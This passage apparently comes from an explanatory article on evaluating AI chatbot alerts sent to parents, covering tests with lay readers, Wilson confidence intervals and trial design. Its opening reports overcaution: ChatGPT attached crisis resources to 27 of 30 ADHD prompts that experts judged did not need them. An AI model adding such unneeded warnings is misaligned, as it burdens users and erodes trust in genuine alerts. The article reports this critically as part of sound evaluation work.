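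None of these tests measured how often ChatGPT alerts parents needlessly. The closest result comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of its replies to users, which included 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The institute's experts judged that none of them warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one in response to 27 of the 30. If a system sent parents needless alerts that often, they would soon stop paying attention to them.

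### Testing reports on lay readers

An accurate alert can still lead to a bad decision. To find out whether it does, a company or school can give reports to people like those who will receive them and see what they choose to do:

1. *Collect realistic logs.* Use volunteers' conversations with the names removed, or invented ones that young people have checked for tone. Include clear emergencies, concerns that can wait a few hours, and harmless material that looks alarming, such as Maya's battle scenes. Some logs should leave out a fact that the reader would want.
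2. *Settle the answers first.* Have at least three people with relevant experience, such as a counsellor, a doctor and a parent, separately choose the right action for each log. If they can't agree, leave the log out of the scoring.
3. *Produce the reports with the real system.* Nobody should correct them by hand, because parents will receive the uncorrected versions.
4. *Recruit suitable readers.* They should have no technical training and no part in building the product. Include people who read slowly or have a different first language, and show them the report on a phone.
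5. *Assign the format at random.* For each log, one group sees the report and another sees the raw log. Nobody sees the same case in both formats, since the first would give away the second.
6. *Ask for a decision.* Readers choose between doing nothing, talking within a week, talking today, calling a doctor and calling emergency services. Afterwards, ask them what happened, who said it and what the report leaves uncertain.

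For Maya's Thursday, the right choice would be to talk today. A reader who did nothing and one who called an ambulance would both be wrong, but correcting these errors would require different changes, so the tester should count underreactions and overreactions separately. The tester should also list results for emergencies separately, because a report that led to the right choice in 90% of cases would be unacceptable if the other 10% were all the cases involving suicidal children.

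Comparing readers of the report with readers of the raw log shows what the report adds. If report readers choose as well in two minutes as log readers do in 40, that is a clear gain. Report readers might also choose slightly worse but learn far less about the child's private life, which the tester can check by asking readers what else they remember about the child. If log readers choose much better, the report is probably leaving out something important.

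Small tests give only rough percentages. Suppose 14 of 20 readers choose correctly, or 70%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the *Wilson method*, uses the observed share *p*, the number of readers *n* and *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If 14 of 20 readers choose correctly, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The true share of such readers who would choose correctly could be just under half or well over three-quarters. With 140 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

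Comparing two formats is even harder. If 14 of 20 readers chose correctly with the report and 10 of another 20 did so with the raw log, the report could plausibly be anywhere from 10 percentage points worse than the log to 45 points better. A study would need about 90 readers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 70%. Asking 20 people about six cases each is less precise than asking 120 people about one case each, because someone who misreads one report is likely to misread others.

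Even so, a handful of readers can find bad wording. If a sentence confuses 30% of people, the chance that it confuses at least one of five readers is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A designer can fix that sentence the same day and save the larger test for the final version.

### Whether anyone has measured outcomes

The tests of ChatGPT used invented children, so they couldn't measure whether an alert helped anyone. Burke's survey of parents and the preprint about Beacon don't establish that either, because neither involved randomly assigning families or schools to receive reports and then following what happened to the children.

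Suicide is too rare to be the main outcome in a trial of a reporting system. If 10 in 100,000 young people die by suicide each year, researchers would need about 2.2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction within a year. A smaller trial could measure whether children in difficulty got help within a week, whether an adult punished them, and whether they would confide in someone next time.

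Withholding alerts from one group would be hard to justify if parents already receive them. Researchers could instead compare the current alert with a better-worded one. A drop in worrying messages could mean that children were doing better or that they had learned to avoid certain subjects, so researchers would also need to ask the children in every group, privately, whether they had stopped writing about anything.
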